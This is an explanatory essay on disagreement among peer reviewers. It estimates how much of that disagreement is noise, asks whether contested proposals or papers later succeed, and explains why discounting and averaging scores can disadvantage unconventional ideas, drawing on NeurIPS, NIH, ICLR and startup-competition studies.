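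The same problem affects Sun and Kejriwal's result. If scores can only range from 4 to 7, the standard deviation can be as high as 1.5 for a paper with a mean of 5.5, but only about 1.1 for one with a mean of 6.5. Accepted papers probably had higher means, since 203 of the 246 papers ICLR accepted were among the 246 with the highest means. Higher means alone could have made their scores less spread out.

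The borderline papers in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* are better evidence that disagreement itself hurts a paper's chances, because their mean ratings are close together and far from both ends of the scale. But the estimated effect was also smallest for these papers.

Reviewers may sometimes agree on a paper because its authors persuaded a critic. ICLR reviewers can change their scores after the authors reply. If a reply persuades a critic to raise a 4 to a 7, and the other reviewers gave 7s, the disagreement disappears and the mean rises. The reply then led to both the agreement and the acceptance, even though the paper looks as if it was accepted because reviewers agreed.

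A wide spread in ratings can also mean that one reviewer found a serious mistake the others missed. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the reviews of 8,000 *Nature Communications* papers. Among papers with three reviewers, disagreement was more common when the criticism was harsher on average. If that is also true of rejected papers, some were rejected for a mistake that only one reviewer noticed, which is also why the reviewers disagreed.

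## How much reviewer disagreement is noise?

Nobody has directly measured how much reviewer disagreement is noise. The available evidence suggests that chance accounts for very roughly half of it. The rest comes from differences in reviewers' general severity and in their lasting opinions about particular work.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians often treat a score as a sum:

score = m + q + b + t + e

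In this equation, m is the average of all scores, and q is how much better or worse than average the work is. The reviewer's general leniency or severity is b, t (for taste) is the match between this reviewer and this work, and e is whatever would change if the same reviewer scored the same work again. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the last three level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, terms from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

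Suppose a proposal gets a 9, a 7 and a 5. The reviewer who gave the 5 may give most proposals a 5 (b), may have been tired that day (e), or may have a considered objection to the proposal's theory (t). Only t can reflect principled disagreement, because a severe reviewer marks every proposal down and a tired one might give a 7 next week. But t also includes lasting grudges against a rival school and misreadings that the reviewer would repeat.

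If the parts are independent, their variances add. The share r of the total variance that comes from q is the reliability of a single review, and it is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. The average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.5 with three reviewers and 0.77 with ten.

Researchers need different designs to separate different parts:

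| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers score the same works once | Quality | Severity, taste and chance |
| The same, and each reviewer scores several works | Quality and severity | Taste and chance |
| Each reviewer scores one work twice | Chance | Quality, severity and taste |
| Several reviewers each score several works twice | All four | Nothing |

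Asking reviewers for separate scores on method and importance can show what they disagree about, but not whether they would still disagree if they scored the same work again a month later.

### How far independent panels agree

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

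The 2021 organizers showed the chairs of the disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair sided with the other committee. Some committees did disagree about the value of the work. In other cases, one committee had missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found.

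Agreement on grant proposals can be even lower. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a replica of NIH's process and found no agreement about the applications' quality. In their slides for *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Carnes and Pier put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discussion brought agreement within panels to 0.67 but did not bring the panels closer to one another, and agreement between them was −0.05 afterward. Similarly, at NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

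However, Pier and colleagues used only applications that NIH eventually funded. If the applications are all about equally good, reviewers have little variation in quality to detect, and reliability will be close to zero however careful they are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* with 72 applications to a biomedical program. The reliability of a single review was about 0.4 across all 72, but estimates for the top fifth were low and sometimes zero.

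This is a good objection to the idea that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. It is less reassuring for a funder that accepts one proposal in ten and so has to choose among the best. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) covered a wider range of proposal quality in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They recruited 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals, half of them early versions that NIH had turned down. Each proposal got about 26 reviews. The average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviews. The range of quality was still narrower than in a normal competition, because even the rejected proposals won funding after revision. Hesselberg and colleagues used data from ordinary competitions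 at four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29.

Estimates for machine-learning conferences look higher. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) attributes 38 to 58 percent of the variation in ICLR scores to paper quality, depending on the year. For NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for everything else. They concluded that about half the variation in scores is subjective after correcting for severity.

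The two-committee experiment suggests that quality accounts for less than half of the variation in corrected scores. If it accounted for half, the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at about 0.75. They correlated at 0.55, which implies a share closer to 30 percent. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.50 that the model predicts for two single reviewers. Huang suggests a likely reason for the gap. Reviewers' scores move closer together when they see each other's comments, and this convergence inflates quality's share in a model fitted to the final scores.

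### Severity or taste?

The largest attempt to separate the sources of the remaining variation uses H1 Connect, a website where invited biomedical experts rate published papers as good, very good or exceptional. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges. In its simplest model, differences in the judges' severity accounted for 26 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers accounted for 18 percent.

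They then added the labels that judges attach to papers, such as "new finding" and "controversial." They condensed these into six factors and estimated how much weight each judge gave each one. In this model, judges accounted for 61 percent of the variation, with 11.5 points from severity and 49.5 from differences in their weights. Papers and journals together accounted for 7 percent. Ward and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like noise comes from systematic differences in what judges value.

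However, the design can't separate stable taste from chance. Ward and colleagues report no cases of a judge rating the same paper twice, and there were only about 1.2 ratings per paper. The judge who rated a paper also chose its labels, so someone in a generous mood might call a paper both a "new finding" and "exceptional," and the model would count this as a taste for new findings. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the share due to judges' weights fell from 49 percent to 0.6 percent. This shows that the labels and ratings are connected, but not that a judge would make the same choices again.

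The 61 percent is probably also too high. Judges, papers and journals supposedly account for 68 percent of the variation in ratings together, but by a standard measure the whole model explains only 42 percent. The researchers seem to have added up the variances of the weights without allowing for how much the factors vary. The papers' share may be low partly because judges choose which papers to recommend, so few poor ones appear on the site.

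Differences in how severely reviewers score seem to matter less when reviewers don't choose what they review. They accounted for about 9 percent of the variation at NeurIPS in 2014. At the Norwegian funders, adjusting every reviewer's scores for severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent, so most disagreement there must come from taste or chance.

### Scoring the same idea twice

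To measure how much ratings vary by chance, researchers have to ask the same people again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did so in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea came from a recent paper in the participant's field and was the same in both rounds, although participants didn't know that an idea would return. The reliability estimates come only from this idea.

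The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59, so about 41 percent of their variation came from changes between the two rounds. The typical error in a single rating was 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change wasn't just random fluctuation. But the participants' priorities, such as how much originality counted towards their overall rating, stayed much the same.

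Each participant re-rated a different idea, so the stable 59 percent combines quality, severity and taste. At the Norwegian funders, quality accounts for roughly 25 percent of the variation in single scores. If the same is true here, severity and taste account for about 34 percent and chance for 41 percent. Chance would then make up a little over half of the disagreement, which is the 75 percent of variation not due to quality.

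This estimate is very uncertain because it combines results from different people, scales and kinds of work. Given the margin of error on the Duke result alone, chance could account for anywhere from a third to almost nine-tenths of the disagreement. Some participants may also have remembered their first rating, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Others may have changed their minds for a good reason, such as something they had read, which this calculation counts as chance.

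### Can low agreement be reasonable?

The philosopher Carole Lee, one of the three researchers who responded to Pier and colleagues, argued in 2012 that low agreement can reflect reasonable differences between experts. Her two reasons, as Hill summarizes them in *Disagreements in peer review*, are that reviewers from different specialties may notice different things and that reviewers may disagree about what a criterion such as "significant" or "novel" requires. Lee accepts that outcomes can still be arbitrary if they depend on which perspectives the panel happens to include.

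The evidence on expertise fits her argument. If reviewers disagreed mainly because they didn't understand the work, specialists should agree more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that they would, but found that reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15 percent more. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers with more expertise also gave scores slightly further apart. Funders may send specialists the hardest applications, though, which could produce the same pattern. The Norwegian reviewers who had to assess an application in more depth disagreed about 6 percent less, so some disagreement may come from hasty reading.

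Reviewers notice different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared the reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and found that a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms. But reviewers who list different problems don't necessarily disagree, because each might accept the other's points after reading them.

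Lee's argument about criteria is harder to test. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that Pier's team found reviewers were consistent with themselves, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. They may have disagreed about which weaknesses matter, or some may have been more severe.

Separate scores for method and importance provide a better test. If reviewers mainly differed in how much weight they gave to each, they should agree more on these scores than on the overall score. Forscher and colleagues found no such improvement for importance, as reaching a reliability of 0.5 took 12 reviewers for the overall score but 17 to 21 for a proposal's significance. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two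 committees' average ratings of a paper correlated at 0.27 for potential impact and 0.55 for quality, although the impact rating had just two options and so carried less information.

This fits Lee's claim that experts disagree about what significance is, not just how much it should count. The experts could also be answering a vague question more or less at random. The Duke study gives some reason to doubt that, since ratings of originality were about as repeatable as ratings of overall quality. To settle the question, researchers would need several reviewers to score several proposals twice, and none of these studies did that.

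### Why a small panel's spread is a poor guide

A funder that wants to identify contested proposals normally has only one score from each of a few reviewers. Even if all disagreement were principled, so few scores would give a very imprecise measure of it. To estimate the variance across a whole field from a few scores, statisticians divide the sum of the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n. Call that estimate s². If scores follow a bell curve with a true variance of σ², then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean of n − 1 and a variance of 2(n − 1). Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the relative standard error of the panel's variance:

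√(2(n − 1)) / (n − 1) = √(2 / (n − 1))

With three reviewers, the typical error is as large as the quantity the funder is trying to measure. The last column of the table shows how often the more divisive of two proposals would get the narrower spread of scores. If the whole field scored both, the standard deviation would be 1.5 for the more divisive proposal and 1 for the other.

| Reviewers per proposal | Relative standard error of the variance | Chance that the more divisive proposal looks less divisive |
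|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 31% |
| 5 | 71% | 23% |
| 10 | 47% | 12% |
| 20 | 32% | 4% |

*Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* argues that four reviewers are too few for a precise average. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four has a standard error of half a point, yet NIH calculates averages to a tenth of a point. Pooling ratings of many works improves precision, but not always enough. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used 228 expert ratings of 98 research ideas and estimated a reliability of 0.42, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.61.

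Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and a small panel can easily miss a rare but strong objection. Nine in ten experts would give the earlier proposal a 9 and the tenth would give it a 3, so three randomly chosen reviewers would all give it a 9 about 73 percent of the time, and their scores would have zero variance. A large variance is also hard to interpret because it combines differences in severity and taste with chance, so a bonus based on variance would partly reward luck.

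Agreement within a panel also does not mean that the field agrees. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, for 24 papers, one committee voted unanimously to accept and the other voted unanimously to reject.

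## Does reviewer disagreement predict breakthroughs?

In most studies of research, work that divided its reviewers did no better later than other work with the same average score. In startup competitions, however, disagreement among the judges did predict success. The studies of research are weak tests, partly because funders reject most proposals that only one reviewer loved, so nobody sees what those would have achieved.

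### What the average score predicts

Reviewer disagreement is useful to a funder only if it predicts something the average score doesn't, so its value depends partly on how well the average predicts. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers the grants produced. Among applicants with similar records, papers from a grant that ranked ten percentile points worse received about 15 percent fewer citations. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, reports that the top-ranked grants were twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper in the most-cited 0.1 percent. Clancy considers this difference modest, since very accurate reviewers might have achieved one closer to tenfold.

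In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that ranked in the 20th percentile or better, the range where NIH normally has to choose. Scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. Choosing by score between a grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations would have identified the more cited grant 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two earlier studies of single NIH institutes, one with more than 400 grants and the other with 1,492, had found no relationship between scores and productivity.

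Clancy suspects that the two teams' results differ because Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants can dominate, while Li and Agha estimated percentage differences. But the results are also compatible, because a 15 percent difference in citations matters across thousands of grants even if it is tiny compared with the variation from one grant to the next.

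These studies cover only grants that won funding, so they can't show how well scores separate good applications from bad ones. In 2009, an economic stimulus paid for some applications that NIH would otherwise have rejected. According to Clancy, 4 percent of those led to a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 7 percent of normal grants. But Wang cites a comparison at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute that found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between 165 stimulus grants and 458 normal ones.

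*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) analyzes 5,769 funded and rejected proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Results could be observed only for the funded proposals, so the paper corrects for selection with a statistical model, which assumes that a reviewer's workload affects the funding decision but not how good the research turns out to be. Overall, scores predicted results poorly. Scores from reviewers who had published on closely related subjects predicted them well, but these specialists were much more accurate when they disliked a proposal than when they loved it. If this is true elsewhere, a funder should be careful about siding with one specialist's enthusiasm against another's objection.

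### Disagreement among funded grants

The most direct test for grants is *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* Barnett and colleagues followed the 227 winners among 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The median number of reviewers per application was ten. The researchers counted citations to the 805 resulting papers and adjusted for their age. Grants with the best average scores received about twice the normal number of citations. Once the researchers adjusted for the average score, neither the standard deviation of the scores nor their range (the highest minus the lowest) had a detectable relationship with citations.

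This test could easily miss a few big successes. One grant had 104 times the normal number of citations and a third of the grants had none, so Barnett and colleagues added 0.1 to each grant's relative citations and took the logarithm. Taking logarithms is a standard way to stop extreme results from dominating, but the case for contested research is mostly about extreme results. Suppose two safe grants each get the normal number of citations, a score of 1, while one contested grant scores 0 and another scores 10. The contested pair has five times as many citations in total, yet the average of its logarithms is slightly lower (0.005 compared with 0.095). The researchers also checked their plots for signs that contested grants had more variable citations and saw none, but a sample of 227 grants is too small to reveal much about rare successes.

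Selection is a bigger problem. As described earlier, applications with a lone admirer seldom won, so disagreement about a winner usually meant a lone critic. With the earlier funding line of 8.0, a proposal scoring 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4 just qualifies, while one scoring 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a mean of 5.8 and fails. Both divided their reviewers, but only the first can appear in a study of winners. Such a study can show whether lone critics were right to worry, but not whether lone admirers were right, which is what opponents of averaging want to know.

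Selection can also produce a relationship that doesn't exist among all submissions. Jiang and colleagues found that among 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*, those that reviewers had criticized more strongly received more citations over the next three years. A paper that is published despite harsh reviews probably has something else in its favor, such as an important claim. The data exclude the weak papers that the journal rejected after harsh reviews, so the finding doesn't show that harsh criticism is a good sign among all submissions.

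### Conference papers, including rejected ones

ICLR offers a partial way around this problem because it publishes the scores of papers it rejects, and many authors post those papers online. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined which of all 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 changed the direction of later research. Neither a paper's average score nor the variance of its scores predicted this. The correlation with variance was −0.005, and accepted and rejected papers were almost equally disruptive on average (0.760 and 0.762).

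The measure of disruptiveness comes from the network of citations between the papers. A program takes many random walks through the network, following citations from one paper to the next, and uses them to give every paper two vectors, each a list of 100 numbers. The past vector, p, represents the earlier work the paper is connected to, and the future vector, f, represents the later work. Disruptiveness is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

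Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|)

If later papers stay close to the work that a paper built on, the paper's two vectors point in similar directions and Δ is close to zero. Δ is higher if later papers move away from that earlier work.

Huang probably calculated the correlations from all 22,302 papers that have a disruptiveness score, including 13,716 that ICLR rejected. A caption gives the sample as 8,586 accepted papers, which would bring back the selection problem, but a correlation of −0.005 with the reported p-value of 0.49 implies a sample of roughly 16,000 to 24,000.

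Even so, this is weak evidence that disagreement is uninformative. Nearly 14,000 papers have no disruptiveness score because they have too few citation links to other ICLR papers. Huang reports that 71 percent of the papers ICLR didn't accept never reappeared on the preprint site arXiv or in any other index. That figure may be too high, since Wang found later citation records for about 70 percent of rejected papers. Wang's count left out withdrawn papers.

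Citations from outside ICLR don't count, so a paper that transformed robotics or inspired a series of papers at NeurIPS could look unimportant. More than half of the submissions are from 2024 and 2025 and have had little time to influence later work.

The scores of individual papers are also unstable. When Huang generated fewer random walks in a different order, the new ranking of papers had a slightly negative correlation with the original. A measure this unreliable would show almost no correlation with disagreement even if contested papers were more disruptive. The measure identified the conference's most-cited papers fairly well, but it put *Score-Based Generative Modeling through SDEs*, an award winner that Huang calls field-shaping, at the 26th percentile.

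Studies that counted ordinary citations to ICLR papers have reached different conclusions. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that papers with inconsistent scores received more citations, even among rejected papers. Wang ranked 10,625 rejected papers by the variance of their scores and compared the top of the list with a random draw. Over two years, the high-variance papers had no clear advantage, whereas the papers with the highest average scores did better than a random draw.

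Both could be right if the relationship is weak, because a slight tendency across thousands of papers may be little help in choosing a few. Wang also measured success by a paper's citation percentile. On that scale, a paper that transforms its field can score only slightly higher than one that just reaches the top 5 percent, so the analysis is weak evidence about breakthroughs.

### Startups that divided the judges

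The best evidence that disagreement can predict success comes from business. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, examined 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, most of them in Arizona. A typical startup had five judges, who each independently scored it from 1 to 7. Gius then looked up how both winners and losers were doing in 2023, so the study can include ideas that most of the judges disliked.

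Among startups with the same average score, the ones judges disagreed about more did better. A startup whose scores had a standard deviation 20 percent higher than usual raised about a third more funding and was about 2 percentage points more likely to have at least $1 million in yearly revenue. The table uses a larger but still ordinary difference between startups of one standard deviation, which is 0.45 points for disagreement and 0.87 points for the average score. The changes are in percentage points, or in percentiles for the ranking.

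| Outcome by 2023 | More disagreement, all startups | More disagreement, less distinctive half | More disagreement, more distinctive half | Higher average score, all startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue | +5 | −1 | +9 | +9 |
| Estimated chance of a sale or stock market listing | +4 | −5 | +11 | +14 |
| Rank on Crunchbase, a company database | +2 | −1 | +5 | +10 |

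Disagreement predicted these three outcomes only for the more distinctive half of the startups, whose written descriptions were least like any other startup's. For the other half, none of the figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Gius explains that judges can disagree about any startup through inattention or mistakes, but judges who have all thought an idea through will disagree only if it is unusual. Across all the startups, the average score still predicted the outcomes better than disagreement did.

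Disagreement predicted funding in both halves. Gius suggests this is because many venture capital firms invest whenever one partner is enthusiastic, which would help any divisive startup, good or bad. The size of the effect on funding is also hard to interpret, because Gius used the logarithm of funding plus one dollar. On this measure, one more startup in forty raising $100,000 instead of nothing counts as much as every startup raising a third more.

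Divisive startups were no more likely to go out of business, and Gius concludes that disagreement isn't simply a sign of risk. But Gius could match only 40 percent of the startups to Crunchbase and 28 percent to PitchBook, the two sources of outcome data. A startup that failed early may never have had a profile on either. If that happened more often to divisive startups, the ones that were matched would look safer and more successful than divisive startups as a whole.

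A later version, Gius (2025), appeared in the journal *Strategy Science*. It reports the same main finding and again reports that the relationship is strongest for unique ideas.

### Why a market might reward ideas that experts doubt

Gius argues that a company can't profit for long from an idea everyone believes in, because competitors will copy it. But if most experts doubt a good idea, its founders have time to build a lead, as long as they can persuade a few investors and customers. Gius's example is Airbnb. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson turned it down because he couldn't picture air mattresses on living room floors as the next hotel room, while Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, was enthusiastic.

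Most of this doesn't apply to research. A vaccine works just as well if every expert expected it to, and a method has usually succeeded when other laboratories copy it. Researchers also depend more than startups on winning over doubters, because a startup can do well if a small share of customers love it, while a paper gets many of its citations from the community that reviewed it.

There is a partial parallel, though. If everyone thinks an experiment will work, several groups are probably already planning it, so another grant may bring the discovery forward by only a few months. An idea that most experts doubt may depend on the one group willing to try it, so funding that group could make more difference. Citation counts would miss this benefit because they measure how much people use a result, not how much sooner they got it.

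### What short follow-ups miss

ARPA-E's preference for divisive proposals did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance, according to Wang, but short-term results may be a poor guide to unusual research. In *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to more than a million papers from 2001 over 14 years. They measured novelty by new pairs of journals, as in the ERC study, and classed the top 1 percent of papers in each field as highly novel. The citation counts of these papers were 15 percent more dispersed than those of papers with no new combinations. The highly novel papers also had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent in their field and year.

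In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. The advantage came entirely from citations in other fields, since novel papers were no more likely than ordinary ones to be highly cited in their own.

The conference studies could easily miss this kind of success, because Huang counted citations only within ICLR and the Wang result above covers only two years. The study by Barnett and colleagues is less likely to miss it, because they counted citations from many journals in 2014, at least eight years after reviewers scored the applications. However, the resulting papers came out about four years after the review on average.

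However, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied novel papers, not contested ones. Journal reviewers don't seem to disagree more about novel manuscripts, so contested papers may not gain recognition later than other papers. Even for highly novel papers, 40 percent higher odds would raise a 1 percent chance of becoming a major success to only about 1.4 percent.

### A study that would settle the question

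To find out whether disagreement predicts breakthroughs, a funder would have to choose some projects at random. At least ten reviewers would first score every proposal independently, before any discussion. They would score its methods and goals separately, because Barnett and colleagues suggest that a dispute about methods may just mean the project won't work, while a dispute about goals is more likely to involve a high return that only one reviewer can see.

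The funder would then sort the proposals into groups with similar averages, including some well below the usual funding cutoff, and fund a random selection from each group. Contested and uncontested proposals with the same average would have the same chance of funding. The data would also include proposals that only one reviewer loved, which are usually missing.

The funder would need to follow the projects for ten to fifteen years and count citations from every field. It could also ask experts who don't know the original scores to judge the results. It should mainly compare the share of projects with an exceptional result, defined in advance, because an average can hide a few large successes.

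Such a study would have to be large. If 5 percent of uncontested projects and 10 percent of contested ones produce an exceptional result, the funder would need about 430 projects of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the true rates are 1 percent and 1.4 percent, as for the novel papers, it would need about 11,600 of each.

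Journals could run a cheaper version sooner, because they already have reviews of papers they rejected, some of which were later published elsewhere. The American Physical Society, which publishes physics journals, has begun examining its own records. Antonoyiannakis, in *Is groundbreaking research controversial during peer review?*, combines anonymized referee data with case studies of classic papers to examine whether disagreement between referees could help editors spot transformative work. But rejection can itself reduce a paper's readership and citations, so a journal would have to compare contested papers with uncontested ones that it also rejected.

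## Is it rational to mark down an unconventional idea?

A reviewer may have good reason to mark down an unconventional idea. If most such ideas fail, or if they are hard to judge, the reviewer's estimate should be more cautious than their first impression. This reasoning supports one reviewer's estimate, but it doesn't justify averaging several cautious scores or having a field pursue only the ideas with the best estimates.

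### How much to trust a first impression

Suppose a reviewer knows that the proposals in a competition have an average quality of 5, with a variance of 1. A new proposal strikes the reviewer as an 8. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate lies between the two numbers:

estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = v / (v + u)

Here m is the average quality, v is its variance, x is the reviewer's impression and u is the variance of the error in that impression. For a familiar kind of idea, u might be 0.25, which makes w 0.8 and the estimate 7.4. For an unfamiliar idea, u might be 4, which makes w 0.2 and the estimate 5.6. The two proposals made the same impression, but the reviewer has good reason to score them almost two points apart.

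The same formula raises the score of an idea that makes a bad impression. If both proposals had looked like a 2, the familiar one would get 2.6 and the unfamiliar one 4.4. So if unconventional ideas are as good as others on average and only harder to judge, the formula doesn't lower their average score. Reviewers can justify a lower average only if they also expect less of unconventional ideas from the start. If they expect a 4, the unfamiliar idea that looked like an 8 gets 4.8.

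It is difficult to know how much less to expect from an unconventional idea. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that many unsuccessful projects go unpublished and that the value of a finding may not be clear for years. A reviewer's estimate that, say, nine in ten unconventional ideas fail is therefore probably a guess.

Discounting can also hide disagreement. In the example, reviewers' impressions of the unfamiliar idea have a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.5 for the familiar one. But reviewers multiply their impressions of the unfamiliar idea by 0.2 and those of the familiar one by 0.8, so their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases. This may be one reason Boudreau and colleagues, and Teplitskiy and colleagues, didn't find more disagreement about novel work.

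### The optimizer's curse

Funders have another reason to be cautious, because they choose the proposals that look best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option is more likely to come first if its estimate happened to be too high.

According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if three options are equally good, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With 30 options, it will be too high by about two standard errors. The error is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that if three options are each one standard error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. That estimate is still too high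 by 0.54 standard errors on average, more than twice the figure they first published.

A 2026 post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the mistake is to believe the highest estimate, and that picking the option with that estimate may still be the right choice. If all the proposals are equally hard to judge, discounting shrinks every score by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking.

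The ranking can change when some proposals are harder to judge than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine labels can be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

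The effect on a grant competition could be large. Suppose half the proposals are familiar and half unfamiliar, the two halves are equally good, and the errors are as above. If nobody marks down the unfamiliar ones and the scale has no upper limit, about 96 percent of the proposals that look like an 8 or better will be unfamiliar. Their true quality will average 5.8, compared with 7.7 for the familiar proposals in that group.

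### Fair reviewers can still favor familiar work

Discounting corrects this error, but it turns the advantage that noise gives to hard-to-judge proposals into a disadvantage. If the funder accepts every proposal with an estimate of at least 6, it will accept about 13 percent of the familiar proposals and 1.3 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The two groups are equally good, but the funder can seldom be confident enough about an unfamiliar proposal to accept it.

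Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, model a journal editor who cares only about quality, uses unbiased reviewers and knows more authors in an established research program than in a new one. They prove that even when the two programs produce equally good papers, either the editor will accept a larger share of the established program's papers or the papers accepted from it will be better on average. This holds whatever the shape of the distributions. If they are bell curves and the journal rejects most papers, both will happen.

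Hiding the authors' names prevents this only if the two programs are equally good. If the new program's papers are somewhat weaker on average, more of its good papers will be close to the borderline, where reviewers' errors matter most. Heesen and Romeijn show that, under fairly general conditions, a good paper from the new program is then more likely to be rejected than a good paper from the established one. Their model leaves out any credit an editor gives for novelty, which would favor the new program.

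### Why averaging discounts twice

The discount is right for a reviewer who has only one impression to go on, but a panel has several. If five reviewers with independent errors each think the unfamiliar proposal looks like an 8, each sensibly reports 5.6, so the panel's mean is also 5.6.

But five independent impressions are much better evidence than one. The error variance of their average is 4/5, or 0.8, so w is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and the panel's evidence supports an estimate of about 6.7. Each reviewer discounted as if theirs were the only impression, and averaging can't undo that, however large the panel. With twenty reviewers, the evidence would support 7.5, but the mean would still be 5.6.

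Averaging lowers a familiar idea's score less than an unconventional one's. Five reviewers would each give the familiar idea 7.4, when their combined evidence supports about 7.9. Averaging therefore puts the familiar idea 1.8 points ahead, when the evidence justifies a lead of only 1.2.

This argument is weaker if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. People with the same training may all overrate an idea for the same reason, in which case five favorable impressions provide little more evidence than one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the evidence supports an estimate of only 5.9.

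A funder could avoid the problem by asking reviewers for their undiscounted impressions and how sure they are, then applying the discount once to the combined evidence. Discussion could also help if reviewers tell each other how impressed they were. If they only compare scores of 5.6, each may conclude that the others were lukewarm. If some reviewers discount while others report their first impressions, their scores aren't comparable, and no simple average of them will be right.

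### When uncertainty is an advantage

An estimate of an idea's quality leaves out how much a funder could learn by trying it. After one review, the unfamiliar idea's estimate of 5.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.45 for a familiar idea with the same estimate. The chance that the idea is really better than 7 is about 6 percent for the unfamiliar one and less than 0.1 percent for the familiar one. If a cheap pilot project could reveal an idea's true quality, a funder who ran 50 pilots of unfamiliar ideas would find about three better than 7, but would probably find none in 50 pilots of familiar ideas.

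For this to work, the pilot has to be cheap and informative, and the funder has to be willing to stop. Some good projects would fail an early test. Franzoni and Stephan report that James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, described five years of failure before the first sign of success. If the funder has to pay for the whole project in advance, the uncertainty has no such advantage, although it may still matter if a few successes are worth far more than the rest.

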